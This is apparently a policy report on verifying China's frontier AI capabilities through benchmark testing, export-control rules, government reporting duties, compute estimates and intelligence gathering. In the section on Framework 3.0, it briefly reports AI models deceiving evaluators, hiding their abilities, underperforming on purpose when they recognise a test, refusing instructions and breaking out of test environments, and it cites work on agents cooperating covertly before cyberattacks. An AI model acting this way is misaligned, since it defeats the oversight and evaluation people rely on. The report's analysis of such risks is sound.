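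Some developers now weaken their models before release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tests of these models will understate what the companies can build, and outsiders do not know by how much.

Testing civilian releases reveals even less about military systems, which may depend on classified data, specialised models, and connections to sensors and weapons. It does establish the minimum AI capabilities available to the Chinese armed forces, because they can use any model that the public can download.

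### Whether Beijing is closing its models

Reports that China might withhold its best models from other countries began in July. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) cited unnamed sources who described talks between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for both open source and openness and security and control in the same speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

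Firmer evidence came on 16 October, when two ministries published a draft list of technologies that companies would need a licence to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the list includes the weights of any model that meets one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as performance, safety or use.

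No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by then, but Kimi K3 and three others had passed the second. The rule may be narrower, because The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds the condition that the developer trained the model on "important data", which Chinese regulators define as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

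The draft export controls do not ban open-weight models. Models that are already public are exempt, and the Commerce Ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development, according to the Global Times, a state media outlet, in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October and could release models openly. The rules were still unsettled a month later, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

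Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. The draft rules may have influenced that decision, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, long before the rules appeared. The confirmed facts are a registration requirement, a draft licensing rule and some closed models. Nobody has shown that Beijing ordered a company to withhold its weights. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that the draft signals Beijing could stop the releases if it wanted to, which seems right.

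If the best models did close, foreign evaluators could probably still reach many of them, because the draft exempts apps, websites and online services. But they could no longer test in private, retrain the model or repeat a test on an identical copy. They would also no longer know how many weights a model has, which analysts use to estimate training compute. This is one reason to expect more "speculative" estimates, like the one for Qwen3-Max, and fewer "confident" ones, like the one for DeepSeek-V3. Evaluators would keep the copies they had already downloaded, but these would soon be out of date.

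### Why the true gap may differ

ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured lag because American companies hold their models back for longer. A full correction also has to allow for changes in how long Chinese companies wait:

true lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose public Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, and American companies hold a new model for three months before releasing it while Chinese companies hold theirs for one. The true lag is then nine months. If registration and safety reviews led Chinese companies to wait four months instead of one, the same public lag would mean a true lag of six months.

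Counting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is available only to selected organisations, makes the American lead look larger. CAISI gave it 57% on the test of turning software flaws into attacks, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in that comparison. China may have restricted models too, but American evaluators have no scores for them.

Preparation for public tests makes the gap look smaller than it is, while weak elicitation and deliberately reduced hacking abilities lead tests to understate what Chinese models can do. In 2026, test preparation probably had the larger effect on measured general capability, given the results on PortBench. It is less clear which effect was larger for hacking, and this will become harder to judge if more developers follow Tencent.

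### If a Chinese model suddenly matched the frontier

If a Chinese company released a model in 2027 that equalled the best American one on every published test, the result would have at least five possible explanations, and they would call for different responses. A model merely trained to do well on the tests would need no response, while one trained on chips the US didn't know about would mean that American estimates of Chinese compute were badly wrong.

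| Explanation | Most useful check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Test preparation | New tasks that nobody has published | The score falls sharply |
| Distillation | American companies' account records, and comparison of the models' errors | Large-scale copying, and the same unusual mistakes |
| More compute | Estimate of training FLOP from the model's size and data | A run larger than known chips could support |
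| Better methods | Small models trained with and without the new method | The method gives a large gain at equal compute |
| Theft | Comparison with the American company's own weights, and a search for a breach | Closely related weights, or evidence of stolen files |

Evaluators should start with new tasks, because testing a model on them takes days and could make the other checks unnecessary. Kimi K3 is a mild example of a model that did worse on new tests than on published ones. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that it generally beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on tests that Moonshot published. The government cyber tests then placed it well below the best American models.

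The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as the reason for this uneven performance. Jack Clark of Anthropic writes more broadly in *Import AI 465* (2026) that open-weight models can look strong yet sometimes lack closed models' ability to generalise. Moonshot denies that distillation produced K3's gains and credits changes to the model's design. A weak result on hacking cannot settle the dispute, because too little training on hacking would produce the same result.

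For compute, evaluators can use a standard approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of training tokens

Many large models use only some of their weights to process each token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 50 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50% more than the largest known Chinese training runs. Evaluators can work out the number of weights used per token from the published weights, but they usually depend on the developer for the number of training tokens. This calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, so the real total could be much higher.

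The restrictions that Washington and American companies introduced in 2026 may help separate the causes. Kyle Chan expects defences against distillation to slow the smaller updates between major releases first, and limits on rented chips to slow the flagship models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. If Moonshot lost that access and still caught up on schedule, better methods or uncounted chips would become more likely explanations.

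Theft is hardest to recognise when the thief takes ideas instead of weights. A copied model often keeps detectable similarities to the original even after further training, and the American company could look for them. A model built with a stolen training method would look the same as one whose developers had invented the method themselves, so evidence of theft would have to come from a security investigation. If the Chinese company kept its weights closed, evaluators would also be unable to compare them with the American model's weights or measure the model's size directly. They could still establish that China had caught up, but would have much less evidence of how it had done so.

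## Reporting requirements

A developer knows much of what outside testers have to estimate, including how much compute it used and how good its unreleased models are. Governments can order companies to report some of this information. The reports go to whichever government has authority over the company, which for a Chinese developer is mainly the Chinese government.

| Who reports to whom | What they disclose | Penalty for failing to | Would the US or its allies see it? |
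|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers to Beijing | Training data, algorithms and safety assessments of public services | Warnings, fines, suspension of the service | Only the public lists of approved services |
| Developers to the EU, as a foreign market | Training compute, technical documents, serious incidents | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | EU officials would, in confidence |
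| Chip and cloud suppliers to Washington | Customers and destinations | Fines and prison under export law | Yes |
| Governments to each other | So far, only AI incidents | None | Yes, if Beijing chose to send it |

Whoever files a report may have reasons to leave things out, so its value to a verifier depends on whether other evidence can confirm or contradict it.

### What Chinese developers tell Beijing

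China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, calls the assessment a pivotal step in bringing such a product to market.

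Regulators can also inspect providers. Article 19 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, as translated in AGORA, requires a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. Officials must keep confidential any trade secrets they learn. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and other laws on cybersecurity and data also allow fines.

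The security assessment is mostly about content. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* covers training data, the model's answers and the provider's safety measures. Providers who check answers by hand must sample at least 1,000, and at least 90% of those must be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks on its list concern matters such as political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking, so a foreign government that obtained the whole assessment might learn little about the model's most dangerous abilities.

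Foreign governments can normally see only the regulator's periodic lists of approved services, which give each service's name, its provider and the date, but no technical details. According to a summary reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the registry had 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms by April 2025, and the filings were largely opaque. The lists help identify which companies offer AI services, but not which of them have frontier models.

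### Internal, military and open-weight models

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. If Alibaba trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and used it only to help its own engineers build the next one, the Measures would not require the company to file anything. They also would not cover a model that the Chinese armed forces ran for their own use. The Alibaba example matters most for the proposals to pace automated AI development.

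The requirements cover open-weight models less clearly. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. Zhao also said that regulators can examine how a company trained the model behind a public service. That narrows the gap in reporting for a company like DeepSeek, which runs its own chatbot, but leaves it wide for a model that no public service uses.

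Beijing probably knows more than these rules require companies to report. Its talks with companies about restricting foreign access to Chinese models also covered unreleased ones, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. Officials could learn more under the draft export rules, because applying the 10²⁶ FLOP condition would require companies to state their training compute. But the US would not see those statements without an agreement or a leak.

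### Framework 3.0

China's most direct official discussion of frontier risks is in a non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the framework on 14 September. Research institutes and companies helped draft it under the guidance of China's internet regulator.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that the speed and direction of its development might escape human control. It lists models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It also describes models that performed worse on purpose once they recognised a test, and others that broke out of a test environment into real systems outside it.

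Zhao notes that the framework calls for developers to validate safety during training but gives no independent evaluator a legal right to watch. Amodei's proposal would go further by placing an outside evaluator inside the laboratory, with continuing access while a company trains a model, but it was also a proposal and not American law.

The framework could still influence later rules. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the previous version drew on many of China's leading AI policy and standards experts, as well as Alibaba and Huawei, and suggested that it might become a foundation for future policy. Version 3.0 is good evidence that Chinese officials know about these risks, but weak evidence of what any Chinese laboratory does about them.

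### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, so it gives American allies a legal way to question Chinese developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Foreign providers generally also need a representative in the EU.

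The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer can argue that the model does not pose this risk. Unless this argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these duties.

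Epoch estimates that Qwen3-Max was trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. If that is right and Alibaba offers the model in the EU, it should have notified the Commission. But if the estimate is twice the true figure, the model falls below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is well below it.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Z.ai's maximum would be €15 million, roughly a sixth of its 2025 revenue, while Alibaba's would be 3% of turnover, or several billion dollars. A company with little business in Europe might leave the EU market, and the Commission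 could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets:

- One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not publish the list of recipients.
- The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

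The news site Arab48 reported in October that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the Commission's requests for information, and that the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48 did not name the companies, and a request is not a finding that a company broke the law. It is unclear whether the Chinese companies received the questions about safety or the ones about training data. The title of cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names only the two American companies.

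Some Chinese developers may have supplied information under the EU AI Act, but there appears to be no public record of one notifying the European Commission of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if one has, the US would not automatically learn of it, because the Act requires officials to protect confidential business information. The Act also excludes military systems, and a Chinese company can avoid most of the Act's duties by keeping a model out of Europe.

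### What American rules reveal about China

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the closest thing the US has had to a national reporting system for frontier AI. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the results of safety tests and how they protected model weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

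The part most relevant to China concerned cloud companies. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty depended on this rule, which the department had not made final when Biden left office. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, nevertheless lists large foreign cloud jobs among the things American companies had to report.

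Such reports would be valuable because American companies would be providing information about Chinese ones. A reporting rule could require the big cloud providers to disclose the figures they refused to give ChinaTalk. The reports would still miss chips that Chinese companies rent from non-American providers, unless those providers had to report as a condition of buying the chips. Customers can also rent through a subsidiary or reseller, so a provider has to find out who ultimately controls the account.

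Export controls already require some reporting. A company that applies for a licence to export advanced chips must name the buyer and the intended use, and lying about either can mean up to 20 years in prison. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that cloud companies might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This pressures suppliers to ask questions, but a supplier that doesn't know what its customer is doing has little to report. The stricter rental rules of November 2026 give companies that can no longer rent openly more reason to hide behind an intermediary.

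State laws now supply some of the information that Washington stopped collecting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, places its strictest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a safety framework and give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger to life. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

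Americans learn very little about China from these laws, because no released Chinese model is known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The laws are relevant mainly because they cover internal use, which China's Interim Measures do not. If the US government wanted China to report on internal models, it could cite an American state that already requires this, but it has less to cite at the federal level. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August but decided not to publish it.

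### What Chinese companies publish voluntarily

Chinese developers disclose more about how they build models than about the models' dangers. Technical reports on open-weight models often give the number of weights, the amount of training data and details of the training method. DeepSeek also publishes for users a general explanation of its models and how it trains them.

Safety results are much rarer. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6%, or about 31, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Companies may test more than they publish. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for frontier risks.

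Chinese companies have also been slow to publish safety frameworks, in which a developer says what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared eight developers and listed frameworks for the five American companies but none for the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese.

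DeepSeek changed this on 3 December 2026, when it published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) says that it applies to models DeepSeek has developed but not yet released. For each risk, DeepSeek places the model in one of three tiers:

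- **L1:** less capable than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes its safety tests.
- **L2:** at least as capable as the best open-weight model, but behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek must do further risk analysis, and an internal ethics committee must approve publication.
- **L3:** as capable as the frontier or more so. DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

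*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal and other teams, and can invite outside experts. It also reports that DeepSeek turns off its online service's safeguards when testing every model it plans to publish, because people who download the weights do not get them. The article adds that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

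The tiers could be useful to foreign analysts. If DeepSeek rated an unreleased model L3 for cyberattacks, it would be saying that it had caught up with the frontier in hacking. But the policy asks the company to record its safety analysis internally, so outsiders might never see the rating. They could also have trouble following changes in the policy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

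### The dispute over DeepSeek's training costs

DeepSeek reported in its December 2024 technical report on V3 that training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Many commentators took this as the whole cost of catching up with American laboratories, while others suspected that DeepSeek was hiding chips.

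Outsiders can partly check the claim. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, and DeepSeek said that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The reported chip time is about 10¹⁰ seconds, so each chip would have averaged 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That is about a third of an H800's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or a sixth of its maximum in 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both fractions are believable. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the chip time, its chips would have had to run faster than their maximum speed. The check isn't fully independent, because the number of tokens also comes from DeepSeek.

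SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total. The technical report is consistent with this estimate because it covered only the final training run and explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments. The cluster it reported was about 4% of SemiAnalysis's estimated total, so DeepSeek's figure was probably accurate for the final run but a poor guide to the company's total compute. An agreement that relied on reports would therefore have to specify whether a company must count failed runs, experiments and rented chips.

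### Reports between governments

The United States and China have so far agreed only to a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the Center for AI Safety describes in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. Neither country has to declare its chips, data centres or training runs to the other.

Such declarations can be useful even when they are false. In 1992, for example, North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples indicated several operations in different years. This contradiction gave the agency a specific reason to demand access to two more sites, even though the samples did not reveal how much plutonium North Korea had. North Korea refused, and its refusal became part of the case against it.

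### Comparing reports with other evidence

How evaluators can check a claim depends on what is being claimed. They can rerun the tests behind published results if they have the model's weights. They can check a reported training run against the model's size, as in the DeepSeek case, and a reported number of chips against sales records or the cooling at a site.

Suppose a Chinese company declared that a data centre held 20,000 H100s. At 1.4 kW per chip, it would need about 28 MW, but satellite images show enough cooling for 140 MW. The usual error in such estimates is far too small to explain a fivefold difference. The company might be waiting for more chips, or it might have left some out of its declaration. An investigator could ask for delivery schedules and electricity bills, then check them against each other and the company's other claims.

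Comparing two reports about the same thing can also expose a problem without satellites, as it did with Megaspeed's import records and Nvidia's own count. Belfield proposes a similar comparison for data centres, in which owners would report how they used their chips and inspectors would check those reports against what they found. Belfield also suggests denying advanced chips to companies that refuse oversight. That would put some pressure on Chinese developers while they still want Nvidia's chips, but much less on those that can manage with Huawei's.

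Requiring reports also makes it an offence to lie in them. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined for giving the Commission false or misleading information, even if officials haven't proved that its model is dangerous. Incomplete answers can also show the authorities whom to question first, for example if nine developers state their training compute and a tenth leaves the space blank.

All of these checks work best when investigators already know that a company, site or model exists. If a government left an entire laboratory out of its declaration, every declared figure could still be accurate, and the comparisons above might not reveal the omission. Investigators would need other evidence, such as an unexplained shipment of chips or testimony from someone who worked there.

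## Espionage and open-source intelligence

Without Beijing's consent, espionage is the main way for foreign governments to learn about unreleased Chinese models and private plans. Intelligence agencies try to recruit people such as engineers at Chinese laboratories, and they also intercept messages and break into computer networks. Outsiders know very little about how well this works. The agencies also use open-source intelligence (unrelated to open-source software), which is evidence that anyone can obtain legally, such as tenders and scientific papers.

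### What each source can add

In the United States, the CIA recruits human sources, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and a third agency analyses satellite images. *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata et al., 2024) explains that the American agencies developed around such collection methods. A question such as "has Alibaba started a very large training run?" therefore involves several agencies.

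The table shows what each source could reveal about the four things a verifier wants to know.

| Source | Hardware | Use | Capability | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sources | Purchases missing from company accounts | Which team has the chips | Internal test results | What executives and officials say in private |
| Intercepted communications | Orders and delivery problems | Messages about a training run | Engineers' discussion of results | Instructions from officials |
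| Access to networks | Lists of servers | Logs of what the chips did | Test records, possibly the weights | Planning documents |
| Financial and customs records | Shipments, payments and buyers | Rental contracts | Almost nothing | Who is paying |
| Public material | Tenders and building approvals | Job advertisements | Papers and technical reports | Military tenders, speeches |

An agency could answer the most questions at once by gaining access to a company's network. Suppose it copied a log showing that 20,000 H100s had worked on a single job for six weeks. At 40% utilisation, that is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice Epoch's estimate for Qwen3-Max. The agency would also learn from the log whether the job was training or inference. If it copied the weights too, evaluators could test the unreleased model as thoroughly as an open-weight one.

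Human sources are probably the best way to learn what an AI project is for, since plans are often discussed but not written down. But a source knows only what their job exposes them to, and may exaggerate or repeat a rumour. If two informants repeat the same rumour, their reports count as one piece of evidence, and their handlers may not realise that the reports share an origin.

Financial and customs records are most useful for tracking hardware, as the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases showed, but they are much less useful once the chips reach their owner.

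Job advertisements, tenders and patents provide public evidence about Chinese AI development. A company that advertises for engineers to run training on tens of thousands of Ascend chips probably has a cluster of about that size, or expects to get one. Tenders can give some evidence of military use. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 343 AI-related contracts among about 66,000 public purchase records from Chinese military units and defence companies. A contract shows that a military unit wanted a system, but not whether the system worked. Patents are less timely because patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months, and frontier AI advances in that time.

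Usher and colleagues think American agencies make too little use of public and commercial data. They recommend that the government partner with private companies as a first step, while it works towards a dedicated open-source organisation.

### DeepSeek and the record of surprise

Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said American intelligence agencies were "caught off guard" by DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. He also said that they had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress in AI and that their penetration of Chinese technology companies was "still quite low".

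Warner's committee receives classified briefings, so he is in a better position to judge than most critics. But the article does not specify what he thinks the agencies missed. They may have overlooked DeepSeek, or followed the company but underestimated its next model. Or analysts may have seen R1 coming but failed to get senior officials to listen.

Some of the evidence was public. In December 2024, DeepSeek published its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. An agency with no informants in China could have read that report weeks before R1 appeared. This suggests that the surprise was at least partly a failure to interpret public material, which more informants would not have fixed.

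Low penetration is a bigger problem for finding secret projects, because it determines how much analysts can conclude from hearing nothing. Suppose they start out thinking that there is a 20% chance of a secret frontier project somewhere in China, and no report of one arrives. (The figures are invented, and the calculation ignores false reports.)

| Chance that agencies would have heard of a real project | Chance that a project exists, after hearing nothing |
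|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 90% | 2% |

If Warner is right, American agencies are near the top of this table, where silence is barely reassuring.

The second public report of surprise is weaker. On 24 June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that China and Japan had "gotten closer, faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". Axios cited officials for the view that the rise of these models helped explain that week's Five Eyes warning on cyber threats, but it named no source for the claim about what the agencies had anticipated and did not say what they had forecast. If the agencies had expected China to stay 6 to 10 months behind on hacking, AISI's later finding of a 4 to 7 month gap would count as a surprise, but CAISI's data showing the overall gap widening would not.

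The Japanese example, Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra, is also a different kind of progress because it switches between publicly available models, including American ones. Its performance is weak evidence of how well a Japanese company could train its own model.

Both reports of surprise are about models that companies had released. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese might well have "things privately that are really, really good". He offered no evidence, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can disprove his claim.

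We can't work out a success rate from two known surprises. An agency that correctly predicted a Chinese model would have good reason to keep quiet, since saying so could expose its source. Some failures also stay hidden, because nobody knows about a project that every agency missed. The record supports the modest claim that American intelligence has not reliably prevented surprise, even about companies that publish a lot.

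### What American agencies have to do

In its March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. The AI section lists China's advantages as its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. It does not estimate how far behind China is, how many chips it has or what its unreleased models can do.

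AI featured much more prominently in this assessment than in those of 2024 and 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The judgement about China changed less, since the 2025 edition had already described a national strategy to overtake the United States by 2030. Classified reports may contain far more precise estimates, but the public ones mainly show that the agencies consider the subject important.

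Public orders to US intelligence agencies deal more with their own use of AI than with spying on Chinese laboratories. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how fast American national-security agencies and competitors such as China were adopting AI. The US may not know enough to make that comparison. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told Hindustan Times that there was still a "huge gap" in understanding how far China had used DeepSeek for military and intelligence purposes.

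The AI passages in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* are about how agencies choose and test AI systems for themselves. The bill for the following year, which the committee sent to the full Senate in August 2026, would do more. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes several relevant measures:

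- The Director of National Intelligence would have to analyse the risks of an AI export at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed it.
- The NSA would run a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence on threats with frontier AI developers.
- The head of the NSA would direct and coordinate signals intelligence across all the agencies.
- A fellowship would send intelligence staff to work at technology companies and bring the experience back.

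The committee also wants counterintelligence officials and AI developers to exchange information, including on attempts to extract a model's abilities. This could help the government learn more about Chinese distillation than any single company knows.

None of the 11 sections in the bill's AI title orders agencies to collect more intelligence on Chinese laboratories. The committee did order a review of current collection on China's activities between the Earth and the Moon, a plan to improve that collection and a five-year budget. A similar order on AI may exist in the classified annex, where the committee puts its detailed spending instructions.

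Another proposal, listed in With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), would require the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military to assess China's progress toward artificial general intelligence, commonly understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The public might be able to read this assessment, and if the Pentagon published its forecasts each year, outsiders could eventually compare them with what happened.

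### The proposal for a joint organisation

The Institute for Progress has made the most detailed public proposal for spying on Chinese AI. It wants the NSA, CIA and FBI to target Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, lead researchers and chip companies, as well as the laboratories' computer systems and the firms that service them. Staff from the three agencies would work in one place, under common leadership and on shared computer systems. Analysts at every agency that follows Chinese technology would have access to the raw reports, and private AI specialists would help interpret them. The joint team would mainly produce warnings that Chinese AI development was about to pose a serious risk, that someone was evading export controls or that a developer was breaking a commitment.

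Sharing raw reports more widely across agencies could help because the clues are scattered. An analyst who saw a chip shipment, an intercepted complaint about a failed training run and a researcher's sudden change of job together might learn much more than three analysts in different agencies who each saw one. The main objection is that if more people can read raw reports, one traitor or one stolen password can expose more sources. The United States has reason to take this risk seriously, since The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Some restriction on access seems worth keeping, at least for reports that could identify a person.

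The Institute for Progress separately recommends that intelligence agencies track foreign compute much as they track nuclear material to support international inspectors. It reasons that governments might want a deal on AI before the technology for verifying one is ready. The agencies would then have to do much of the work of certifying the other side's compliance. They would also have to look for undeclared data centres under any agreement, however good the verification technology at declared ones.

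### Sharing with allies

American intelligence agencies work most closely with those of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes. The five countries' joint warning in June shows that their governments can agree on a public message about frontier AI. It was mostly advice to companies on protecting themselves, so we can infer little from it about how much intelligence on China they share.

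Much of the useful evidence is outside this group. Malaysia has customs records, Singapore has jurisdiction over Megaspeed, and companies in Taiwan and South Korea know who bought their chips and memory. Usher and colleagues criticise the traditional "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which each partner deals mainly with Washington, and would replace it with a network in which partners also work with one another. The 2027 bill takes a step in this direction by directing the Director of National Intelligence to work with the Five Eyes on better cooperation with Indo-Pacific partners, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

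### Chinese spying on American laboratories

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, the testimony on AI concerned Chinese spying on American companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials asked for more resources to protect those companies. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms.

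McMaster's criticism is evidence about American defences. A country can be bad at protecting its own secrets and still be good at stealing those of others, so the criticism neither supports nor weakens Warner's.

When counterintelligence officers catch a spy, they learn what the spy was after. If Chinese agents kept trying to steal a particular training method, analysts could infer that Chinese laboratories probably did not have it yet. If the agents succeeded, analysts would have to expect faster progress than China's chips and published research imply.

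### Why AI is a difficult target

A training method leaves far fewer traces than a large training run. It can be worth months of progress and still be explained in a short conversation. Perhaps a dozen people know it before the company uses it in a large model. Developing it may require no unusual purchases or new buildings, so an agency could monitor every supplier of a laboratory and still miss it.

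China has also made its people and records harder to reach. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Less travel means fewer chances for foreign agencies to recruit someone and fewer ordinary conversations at conferences. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations, conference papers and official statistics. The Journal reported that year that American think tank studies based on public Chinese data had helped prompt such restrictions. Open-source research is useful partly because anyone can check it, but publishing it can make the next study harder.

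Analysts also have to understand what they collect. An intercepted message might give a model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text. A lower loss usually means a better model, but two companies' figures are comparable only if both tested on the same text and measured the error in the same way. An analyst who didn't know this could report a breakthrough that hadn't happened. Agencies' own AI tools may not help much. In 2025, according to Hindustan Times, many agencies insisted on building their own software around commercial chatbots, which often left them far behind the latest public models. The proposed fellowship and the use of outside specialists would both help, though people who can judge a frontier training run can earn much more at frontier AI companies.

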